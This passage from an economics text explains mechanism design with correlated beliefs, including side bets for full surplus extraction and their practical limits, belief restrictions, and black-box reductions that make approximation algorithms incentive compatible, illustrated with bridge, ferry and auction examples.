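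With finitely many types, the planner can design such a bet for a given type whenever that type's beliefs about the other agents are not a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. The bet breaks even for that type and loses money for any other type that pretends to be it. If every type meets this condition, the planner can make the bets large enough to implement any rule.

The planner can also use such bets to collect more money. Crémer and McLean showed that the bets can let her collect the entire expected value and leave the agents with no expected surplus, as the seller does in Myerson's auction with correlated values. Economists call this *full surplus extraction*.

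### Are side bets realistic?

Few economists think full surplus extraction describes real institutions. Crémer and McLean themselves thought it was probably "counterfactual", as Ollár and Penta (2025) recall in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*. But they also warned against returning to the independence assumption, since a small departure from it can change the results completely.

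The size of the bets is one reason for doubt. If the types in the perverse example agree with probability $a>1/2$, the smallest bet that breaks even for honest residents and deters lying pays $(1-a)^2/(2a-1)$ for a match and charges $a(1-a)/(2a-1)$ for a mismatch.

| Chance that the types agree | Received if reports match | Paid if reports differ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
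| 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 51% | 12.0 | 12.5 |

A bet can work at 51% but not at 50%, and even at 51% residents must risk more than 12 times the value of the bridge. The theory applies equally to weak and strong correlation, but in practice only strong correlation gives the planner realistic bets.

*Risk aversion* makes large bets worse. Quasi-linear utility implies that residents care only about the average result of a bet. Someone who dislikes risk would rather stay out of a bet that only breaks even on average, and at 51% the standard deviation of the result is about 12. The planner can compensate residents for the risk, so risk aversion need not make a rule impossible to implement, but the compensation uses up the money that the bets were supposed to raise. When the correlation is strong, the bets are small and require little compensation.

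Residents may also be unable to pay the charges. If nobody can pay more than 1, the value of the bridge, the break-even bet is feasible only when the types agree at least 62% of the time. Below that, the planner can use rewards instead of charges. To illustrate such rewards with 75% agreement, suppose she pays each resident $1/2$ for a match and charges nothing for a mismatch. Honesty is still optimal, and each resident receives $3/8$ on average. The rule therefore remains implementable under limited liability, but the planner has to pay for it, and when the types agree 51% of the time she pays each resident about 12.5 on average.

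The bets also encourage collusion. In the perverse example, suppose both residents always say no. Their reports always match, so each receives $1/8$, and the town always builds. Neither gains by changing their report, so this is another equilibrium, and both residents prefer it to reporting honestly.

The most serious objection is that the planner must know what the residents believe. Suppose she designs the bet for 75% agreement, but the residents think the figure is 70%. A high type then gains 0.1 by lying. If she doubles the bet, honesty is optimal for any figure of at least $2/3$. But at 70%, an honest resident loses 0.05 on the doubled bet and would prefer not to take part. She can offset this loss with a subsidy of 0.05. In this example, the planner can therefore implement the rule with only rough knowledge of the residents' beliefs, but she needs exact knowledge to take the entire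 surplus.

Zvika Neeman further objected in 2004 that full surplus extraction requires an agent's beliefs to reveal the agent's value. Suppose some residents are newcomers who, whatever their own value, think the other resident is equally likely to want the bridge or not. Newcomers then expect the same result from any given bet whether or not they want the bridge, so no bet can separate the two types. Adding the two types' honesty constraints cancels the payments again, so the rule must satisfy marginal monotonicity under the newcomers' beliefs. The perverse rule fails because a newcomer who says yes instead of no lowers the chance of building from $1/2$ to zero.

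Defenders can reply that such coincidences are exceptional. Hellwig cites results by Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong, and by himself and Alia Gizatulina, that in nearly all models of beliefs, in a topological sense, the planner can elicit preferences without leaving the agents a surplus. But he adds that robustness is a different question, and that the mechanisms tend to be "highly nonrobust". Some bet would work for almost any beliefs the residents might hold, but a planner who does not know their beliefs cannot tell which bet to offer.

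### What a planner can do with partial knowledge

A planner may know the residents' beliefs exactly, know nothing about them, or know something in between. Ollár and Penta treat these cases generally for agents whose types are numbers in an interval, and they allow values to depend on other agents' information. For each type of each agent, the planner has a set of beliefs about the other agents that she considers possible. Ollár and Penta call these sets *belief restrictions*. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting honestly is best for every type under every belief in that type's set. This is the Bayes-Nash constraint when each set contains a single belief, and the dominant-strategy constraint when each set contains all beliefs and values are private.

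Ollár and Penta prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, all payments that satisfy this requirement have the same structure. Agent $i$ pays the amount given by the envelope formula with the others' reports held fixed, minus the proceeds $\beta_i$ of a side bet. For every belief $b$ that the planner considers possible for type $x_i$, the bet must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\mathbb E_b\big[\beta_i(r,x_{-i})\big]\Big|_{r=x_i}=0.$$

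A very small lie must therefore not change the bet's expected payoff. The bet must also offset any gain from larger lies that remains after the envelope payments.

Under what Ollár and Penta call *generalized independence*, the set of possible beliefs is the same for all of an agent's types. Each belief $b$ in the set must then satisfy the equation at every report $r$, so the average result of the bet does not depend on the report. Side bets are therefore useless, and if any payments implement the rule, the envelope payments do. Ordinary independence and complete ignorance about beliefs are both examples. Monotonicity and marginal monotonicity are thus cases of a single test and differ only in how many beliefs the planner has to allow for.

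Revenue equivalence requires even less. If the belief sets of all of an agent's types share at least one belief, even if they otherwise differ, the rule determines the agent's expected payment under that belief, up to a constant. When beliefs vary more freely, revenue equivalence can fail even with private values. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris describe work by Morris and Hanming Fang in which each bidder also sees a noisy signal of the opponent's value. First-price and second-price auctions then raise different amounts, and neither always raises more.

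The opposite result holds if beliefs change with types in a way the planner knows. Suppose she knows the expected value that each type of an agent assigns to some function of the others' types, and this value always rises or always falls with the agent's type, at a rate bounded away from zero. Ollár and Penta call this a *responsive moment condition* and prove that the planner can then implement any rule without knowing anything else about the agents' beliefs.

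In the main example, a government decides how much to spend on reducing pollution. Two people have productivities $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the government wants to spend $x_1+x_2$. Each unit of spending is worth $x_1$ to the first person but costs the second person $x_2$. A higher $x_2$ raises spending but makes the second person want less of it, so the rule fails the test for dominant strategies. Under the envelope payments, the second person gains $(r-x_2)^2/2$ by reporting $r$ instead of $x_2$, so reporting truthfully is the worst choice.

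Now suppose the government knows that each person expects the other's productivity to be half their own on average. It can offer the second person a bet that pays

$$4x_1r-r^2.$$

The second person expects $x_1$ to be $x_2/2$, so the bet is worth $2x_2r-r^2$ on average, or $x_2^2-(r-x_2)^2$. Lying lowers the bet's average value by $(r-x_2)^2$, twice what it gains elsewhere, so honesty is strictly best. This calculation uses only the average of $x_1$, so it does not matter how the second person's beliefs are spread around that average.

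Unlike Crémer and McLean's planner, the government cannot take the whole surplus. If the first person is honest, the spending is worth $\frac32x_1^2$ to them on average. Under the envelope payments, they keep $x_1^2$ of this. If someone who reports zero must pay nothing, the best the government can do knowing only averages is to charge $2x_1x_2$, which leaves the first person $x_1^2/2$ on average. To collect the rest, it would need to know the whole distribution, for example that each person thinks the other's productivity is uniform between zero and their own. Ollár and Penta show that the surplus agents can keep never grows, and may shrink, as the planner rules out more beliefs. They conclude that full surplus extraction comes from the planner's detailed knowledge of beliefs rather than from correlation itself.

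The result shows that correlation does not always lead to absurd conclusions about revenue, but large bets remain a problem. If the expected average responds only $\gamma$ times as strongly to a person's own type, the multiplier on $x_1r$ in the bet must exceed $2/\gamma$, so $\gamma = 1/100$ requires a multiplier above 200.

The planner's knowledge of the average must also be exact. If the government knows only that each person expects the other's productivity to be between 45% and 55% of their own, a second person with productivity 0.50 and one with productivity 0.55 might hold the same belief, under which $x_1$ averages 0.25. Every bet then has the same expected result for both, so the payments cancel when we add their honesty constraints, and the rule fails because the more productive type would get more of the spending that they like less. Rough knowledge was enough in the town with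 two types because their beliefs were far apart, but neighbouring types on an interval have nearly the same beliefs, so even a small uncertainty makes them overlap.

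## Repairing a rule that fails the condition

A rule that fails marginal monotonicity may still make good decisions most of the time. This is often true of *approximation algorithms*, which quickly find a nearly optimal decision when finding the best one would take too long. If types are one-dimensional and independent and the planner knows the prior, she can repair any such rule for Bayes-Nash equilibrium, without lowering its expected surplus, by changing some reports at random before applying it. For dominant strategies, no equally general method can repair rules quickly while preserving their worst-case performance.

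### A fast procedure that is not monotone

Suppose a ferry has 10 metres of deck space, and five people want to bring a vehicle. Finding the most valuable set of vehicles that fits is a *knapsack problem*, and no known method solves every large case quickly. A common shortcut is to round each reported value down to a multiple of some step, here a tenth of the highest report, and find the best set for the rounded values.

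| Owner | Length of vehicle | Value | Steps if Ana reports 10 | Steps if Ana reports 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 10 or 10.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Eve | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Carl | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 |

If Ana reports 10, the ferry takes her with Dan and Eve, because they have 15 steps to Ben and Carl's 14. If she reports 10.2, the steps become slightly larger, and Dan and Eve each lose one. Ben and Carl then win 14 to 13, so Ana loses her place by reporting a higher value.

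Clarke-Groves payments do not solve this problem. They give Ana an incentive to maximise total value, but the shortcut does not always maximise it. If her value is 10.2, she gains by reporting 10, because this raises the total value from 15 to 15.2.

Suksompong (2017) notes in *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* that researchers have found monotone approximation algorithms for some problems, including this one. A *black-box reduction* would avoid the need to design a new monotone algorithm for each problem. It turns any algorithm into an incentive compatible mechanism by running it on chosen inputs, and does not require knowledge of how the algorithm works or which outcomes are feasible.

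### Averaging where the probability falls

Myerson introduced *ironing* to deal with virtual values that fall over some range. Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, apply the same idea to interim probabilities. Where an agent's interim probability falls, they replace it with its average over an interval.

The interval may have to extend beyond the types where the probability falls. In this example, the agent has four equally likely values.

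| Value | Original probability | Averaged over values 2 and 3 | Averaged over values 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After averaging over values 2 and 3, the probability still falls from 0.4 at value 1 to 0.3 at value 2, so the planner must include value 1 in the average too. The agent's expected value from the rule rises from 1.2 to 1.3 because the averaging moves some probability from lower values to higher ones.

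With a continuum of types, let $r$ be a type's rank, meaning the share of the prior below it. Let $q(r)$ be the interim probability at that rank, and let

$$C(r)=\int_0^r q(s)\,ds.$$

The probability $q$ never decreases if and only if $C$ is convex. Averaging $q$ over an interval replaces that part of the graph of $C$ with a straight line. The planner averages $q$ over each interval where a string pulled tight along the underside of the graph, from one end to the other, would not touch it.

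The graph also shows why surplus cannot fall. If values lie between 0 and 1 and $G(z)$ is the probability of a value of at most $z$, the agent's expected value from the rule is

$$\int_0^1\big[C(1)-C(G(z))\big]\,dz.$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the agent has a value above $z$ and gets the good. Ironing does not raise $C$ at any point and leaves $C(1)$ unchanged, so the integral cannot fall.

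### Redrawing reports

To carry out the averaging, Hartline and Lucier change the reports that enter the algorithm:

1. Before anyone reports, use the prior and the algorithm to find each agent's intervals.
2. If an agent's report lies in one of these intervals, replace it with a random draw from the prior, restricted to that interval.
3. Run the algorithm on the resulting reports.

Every type in an interval then has the same interim probability, which is the average over the interval.

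Redrawing an agent's report within an interval does not change the other agents' interim probabilities. Within the interval, redrawn reports follow the prior, as honest ones do, and types are independent, so the other agents face the same distribution of reports as before. The planner can therefore repair each agent's probabilities separately. The algorithm also produces each outcome with the same overall frequency, so its expected costs stay the same.

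A planner builds a bridge when exactly one of three residents says yes. Each resident independently values the bridge at 1 (yes) or 0 (no) with equal probability. The chance of building is $1/4$ after a yes and $1/2$ after a no, so the rule fails the condition because the chance falls as the value rises. To repair it, the planner must pool both types, which means replacing every report with the toss of a fair coin. The chance of building then becomes $3/8$ for both types.

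If residents were honest under the original rule, the expected surplus would be $3/8$, because the town builds with probability $3/8$ and exactly one resident then benefits. After redrawing, the town still builds with probability $3/8$, but the decision no longer depends on who wants the bridge. An average of 1.5 residents want it, so the expected surplus rises to $\frac38\cdot\frac32=\frac9{16}$.

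The planner could also record Ana's report as a no whatever she says. But this would change the odds for the others, since Ben's chance of getting the bridge after reporting yes would rise from $1/4$ to $1/2$.

Redrawing is not always the best repair. Here the planner could do better by recording every yes as a no and every no as a yes. The two types are equally likely, so this also preserves the distribution of reports. The town then builds when exactly two residents say yes. This rule is marginally monotone and gives a surplus of $3/4$. Always building would give $3/2$ if the bridge were free. The original rule was poor, and a repair guarantees only that the result is no worse than the original.

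Ironing interim probabilities also differs from Myerson's procedure. Hartline and Lucier consider bidders whose values are uniform between $3/8$ and $1/2$ with probability one half, and otherwise uniform between $1/2$ and 1. The virtual value drops from $3/8$ to zero at a value of $1/2$. Myerson's procedure gives all values between $7/16$ and $5/8$ the same virtual value, $1/4$. (The paper prints $3/16$, which ignores the fact that values just below $1/2$ are four times as dense as those just above.)

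Suppose there are two such bidders, Ana with a value of 0.6 and Ben with 0.43. Under Myerson's auction, Ana always wins, because her ironed virtual value is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.235. If the planner instead gives the object to the bidder with the higher original virtual value and repairs that rule by redrawing, Ana's report may be redrawn as 0.55. The virtual value at 0.55 is 0.1, so Ben wins.

### Working from trial runs

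The interim probabilities of a complicated algorithm are usually too hard to calculate, but the planner can estimate them by running the algorithm many times on reports drawn from the prior. Because of estimation errors, an agent's interim probability may still fall slightly as the agent's type rises, even after ironing.

To correct this, Hartline and Lucier divide each agent's values into groups and occasionally run a second procedure. It picks one agent at random and serves that agent with a probability that rises in equal steps from 0 for the lowest group to 1 for the highest. With 10 agents and 5 groups, each step adds $1/40$ to an agent's chance of service in this procedure. If a higher report can lower the ironed probability by at most 0.001, running the second procedure 4% of the time is enough to make the combined probability monotone.

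For values between 0 and 1, the resulting mechanism is exactly Bayes-Nash incentive compatible. Its expected surplus is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the original algorithm, and its running time is polynomial in the number of agents and $1/\varepsilon$.

The planner also needs payments, but she cannot calculate the integral in the envelope formula exactly. Hartline and Lucier use a method by Aaron Archer and others that makes the payments correct on average. Suppose the mechanism serves an agent who reported $v$. The planner randomly draws a number between 0 and $v$ and runs a trial of the mechanism with that number as the agent's report and new reports for the others drawn from the prior. If the trial does not serve the agent, the agent pays $v$. If it does, the planner runs further trials with the report $v$ until one serves the agent, and charges $v(1-T)$, where $T$ is the number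 of these further trials.

Let $q(v)$ now be the repaired interim probability for a report of $v$. The first trial serves the agent with probability $\frac1v\int_0^v q(s)\,ds$, and $T$ averages $1/q(v)$. An agent who gets service therefore pays on average

$$v-\frac{1}{q(v)}\int_0^v q(s)\,ds.$$

Multiplying by $q(v)$ gives the payment in the envelope formula. No agent ever pays more than they reported, and the planner needs at most two trials per agent on average.

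### Matching types to reports

Swapping the two reports in the bridge example is a special case of a method that also works for many-dimensional types. Chawla and Sivan (2014), in a survey also called *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, explain it for equally likely types. The planner matches each type with a report to enter for it, using each report once, to maximise total value. With one-dimensional types, the best matching gives the highest type the highest probability, the next type the next highest, and so on, so it is monotone.

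The same holds for multidimensional types, because cyclic monotonicity means that reassigning reports among any finite set of types would not raise their total value.

In the earlier example with types A, B and C, the best matching gives A the ferry, B the bridge and C nothing, which raises the total value from 135 to 140. If the three types are equally likely, the planner can treat each report of A as B, each report of B as C and each report of C as A. Charging 54 for the ferry and 77 for the bridge then makes truthful reporting optimal for all three types.

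If there are too many types to list, the planner can work with a sample. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian (2015), in *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings*, developed the method, which Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, describe in these steps:

1. Draw $m-1$ types from the prior and add the agent's reported type at a random position. These $m$ types are the *replicas*.
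2. Draw another $m$ types from the prior, called *surrogates*.
3. For each replica and surrogate, find the replica's expected value for the outcome of reporting the surrogate.
4. Match replicas to surrogates so that the total value is as high as possible.
5. Enter the surrogate matched to the agent as the agent's report.

The agent in effect competes for the surrogates with the other replicas, which act as imaginary buyers. Since the matching maximises total value exactly, Clarke-Groves payments make honest reporting optimal. Every surrogate is matched once, and an honest agent is equally likely to be any of the replicas, so the report entered for the agent follows the prior and the other agents' interim lotteries do not change.

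Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, independently found a similar method that can assign a type to several surrogates with different probabilities. Dughmi and colleagues compare these methods and report that all of them can keep expected surplus as close as desired to the original algorithm's, but that they differ in how well they ensure truthful reporting.

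| Method | Types | Is honesty exactly optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Hartline and Lucier | one-dimensional | yes |
| Bei and Huang | many-dimensional, finitely many | approximately |
| Hartline and colleagues | many-dimensional | yes if types are discrete, otherwise approximately |
| Dughmi and colleagues | many-dimensional, including continuous | yes |

### Exact honesty with imperfect estimates

The matching needs exact expected values, but the planner can usually only estimate them from samples. Dughmi and colleagues show that even small sampling errors can give an agent a reason to lie. Suppose one option gives Ana a prize worth 2, and another gives her a prize worth 1 or 3, with 1 slightly more likely. She prefers the first option, but the planner's samples will sometimes make the second look better. Ana can prevent this mistake by reporting that the prize worth 3 is worth nothing to her.

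Their solution is for the planner to choose at random, picking option $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v_j}$, where $v_j$ is the option's expected value, between 0 and 1. A large $\lambda$ makes the best option very likely. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 and $\lambda=20$, for example, the planner chooses the better option 88% of the time. These probabilities maximise the expected value plus $1/\lambda$ times their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. The entropy term does not depend on Ana's type, so suitable payments make honesty exactly optimal.

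The planner can choose with these probabilities without knowing any $v_j$. A sampled value can serve as the chance of heads in a coin toss, which gives a coin that lands heads with probability $v_j$ overall. The planner picks an option at random, draws a number $K$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and tosses that option's coin $K$ times. The chance that every toss is heads is

$$\mathbb E[v_j^K]=e^{\lambda(v_j-1)}.$$

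If any toss is tails, she starts again with a newly picked option. The first option to succeed has exactly the right distribution. This can take a very long time if all values are well below 1, so Dughmi and colleagues use a faster version that first raises every value by the same amount. They apply this version to the matching by assigning replicas one at a time, with prices that rise as surrogates fill up.

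The number of samples still grows quickly with the dimension of the type space. By the bound that Dughmi and colleagues cite, about 4,000 surrogates are enough to keep the loss from the ideal matching below 0.1 per agent in two dimensions, but the bound requires about $10^{14}$ in ten dimensions.

*The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) considers a single buyer of $n$ goods whose values for the goods are independent and additive. It proves that, for some algorithms, any general method for turning the algorithm into an implementable rule in time polynomial in $n$ must lower the expected surplus by a factor on the order of $n^{1/4}$. With a single buyer, there are no other reports to average over, so the Bayes-Nash and dominant-strategy constraints are the same.

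Matching can also repair a mechanism that already has payments but is only approximately incentive compatible. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) describes a version that lowers all prices by a small percentage, then matches replicas to surrogates by value minus price instead of value alone.

### Why dominant strategies are harder

For dominant strategies, the planner can no longer repair one agent's incentives without affecting another's. Under "exactly one of three", suppose Ben says yes and Carl says no. Ana's yes then prevents construction, so the planner might build with probability $1/2$ whatever Ana says. But when Ana and Carl both say no, Ben's yes now raises the chance of building by only $1/2$ instead of 1. Hartline and Lucier note that repeated ironing does not generally lead to a monotone rule. There are also too many cases to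 check one by one. With 50 agents and two types each, every agent has about $5.6\times10^{14}$ combinations of others' reports to consider.

Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design*, prove that no fully general reduction can make honesty a dominant strategy, on average over the mechanism's own lotteries, while preserving the algorithm's *worst-case approximation ratio*. This ratio is the lowest share of the maximum surplus that the algorithm achieves for any combination of types. The result applies when each agent's type is a single number and the reduction can run the algorithm but does not know which outcomes are feasible.

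Every polynomial-time reduction worsens some algorithm's approximation ratio by at least a polynomial factor in the number of agents $n$. Suksompong reports that the construction behind this result needs only three feasible allocations and two possible values, with the high value $n^{7/10}$ times the low one. With 1,000 agents, the high value is about 126 times the low one.

Suksompong proves a related result for problems where the planner is always allowed to serve fewer agents. His proof shows how monotonicity causes the difficulty. It uses an algorithm that returns the same allocation $D$ for every combination of reports except one, where it returns a better allocation $C$. To preserve the full surplus in that one case, the mechanism must also return $C$, which leaves out some high-value agents whom $D$ would serve.

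Suppose one of these agents reports a low value instead. By monotonicity, the mechanism still cannot serve that agent, so it cannot use all of $D$ and again needs $C$ to match the algorithm's surplus. Lowering more reports in this way leads to combinations far from the special one, where the mechanism still needs all or a large part of $C$ but has almost no chance of finding it in a polynomial number of trials.

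Suksompong also shows that, with two values, a reduction can meet the less demanding goal of preserving a constant fraction of the surplus for every combination of types if the ratio of the high value to the low one grows at least in proportion to $n$. It cannot do so if the ratio grows only like $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$.

General reductions that need no prior also exist for some classes of problems. *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) gives one for one-dimensional types when any feasible allocation remains feasible after agents swap what they receive. *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dughmi and Roughgarden, 2014) covers multidimensional packing problems for which a fast algorithm can come as close as desired to the maximum surplus.

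For some goals, no general repair performs well even in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Chawla and Sivan describe a planner who divides work among machines with private speeds and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Chawla and colleagues show that every general reduction sometimes makes the average finishing time worse than the algorithm's by a polynomial factor. When the goal is surplus, the planner can repair the rule one agent at a time because surplus is a sum of separate contributions. This does not work for the finishing time, which depends on the loads of all the machines together.

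### Existence and computation

Gershkov and colleagues proved that when types are independent and one-dimensional and utility is linear, every Bayes-Nash mechanism has an equivalent dominant-strategy one. Combined with ironing, their theorem implies that for any algorithm in this setting, some dominant-strategy mechanism has at least the same expected surplus. The theorem may seem to contradict the limits described above.

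These results are compatible because the theorem shows that such a mechanism exists but does not provide a fast way to find it. The proof minimises a sum of squares over all combinations of types. Three residents with two types each have eight combinations, but 50 residents have more than $10^{15}$. The theorem also preserves expected surplus, whereas Chawla and colleagues require good performance for every combination of types. Hartline and Lucier show that, even for Bayes-Nash equilibrium, their repair can worsen an algorithm's worst-case ratio.

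This leaves open whether a fast reduction to dominant strategies could preserve expected surplus under a known prior. Gergatsouli and colleagues conjecture that it could not, and they prove this for a stronger requirement than dominant-strategy honesty. The requirement is that, for each combination of types, the mechanism's lottery must give at least as much total value as the lottery it would use for any other combination. Meeting it implies that honesty can be a dominant strategy.

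In their example, each of $n$ agents wants service with probability $1/\sqrt n$. The algorithm almost always serves everyone who wants it, but serves nobody if those who want it include many of a hidden group $T$ and few of an overlapping hidden group $S$. If exactly the members of $T$ want service, a fast reduction cannot find $S$ and so cannot find a good outcome for $T$. The stronger requirement then prevents it from serving $S$ well when exactly the members of $S$ want service, because that outcome would also be good for $T$. The reduction also cannot tell whether the agents who want service are the members of $S$, so it must serve fewer agents on almost every input, which lowers expected surplus by a factor on the order of $n^{1/4}$.
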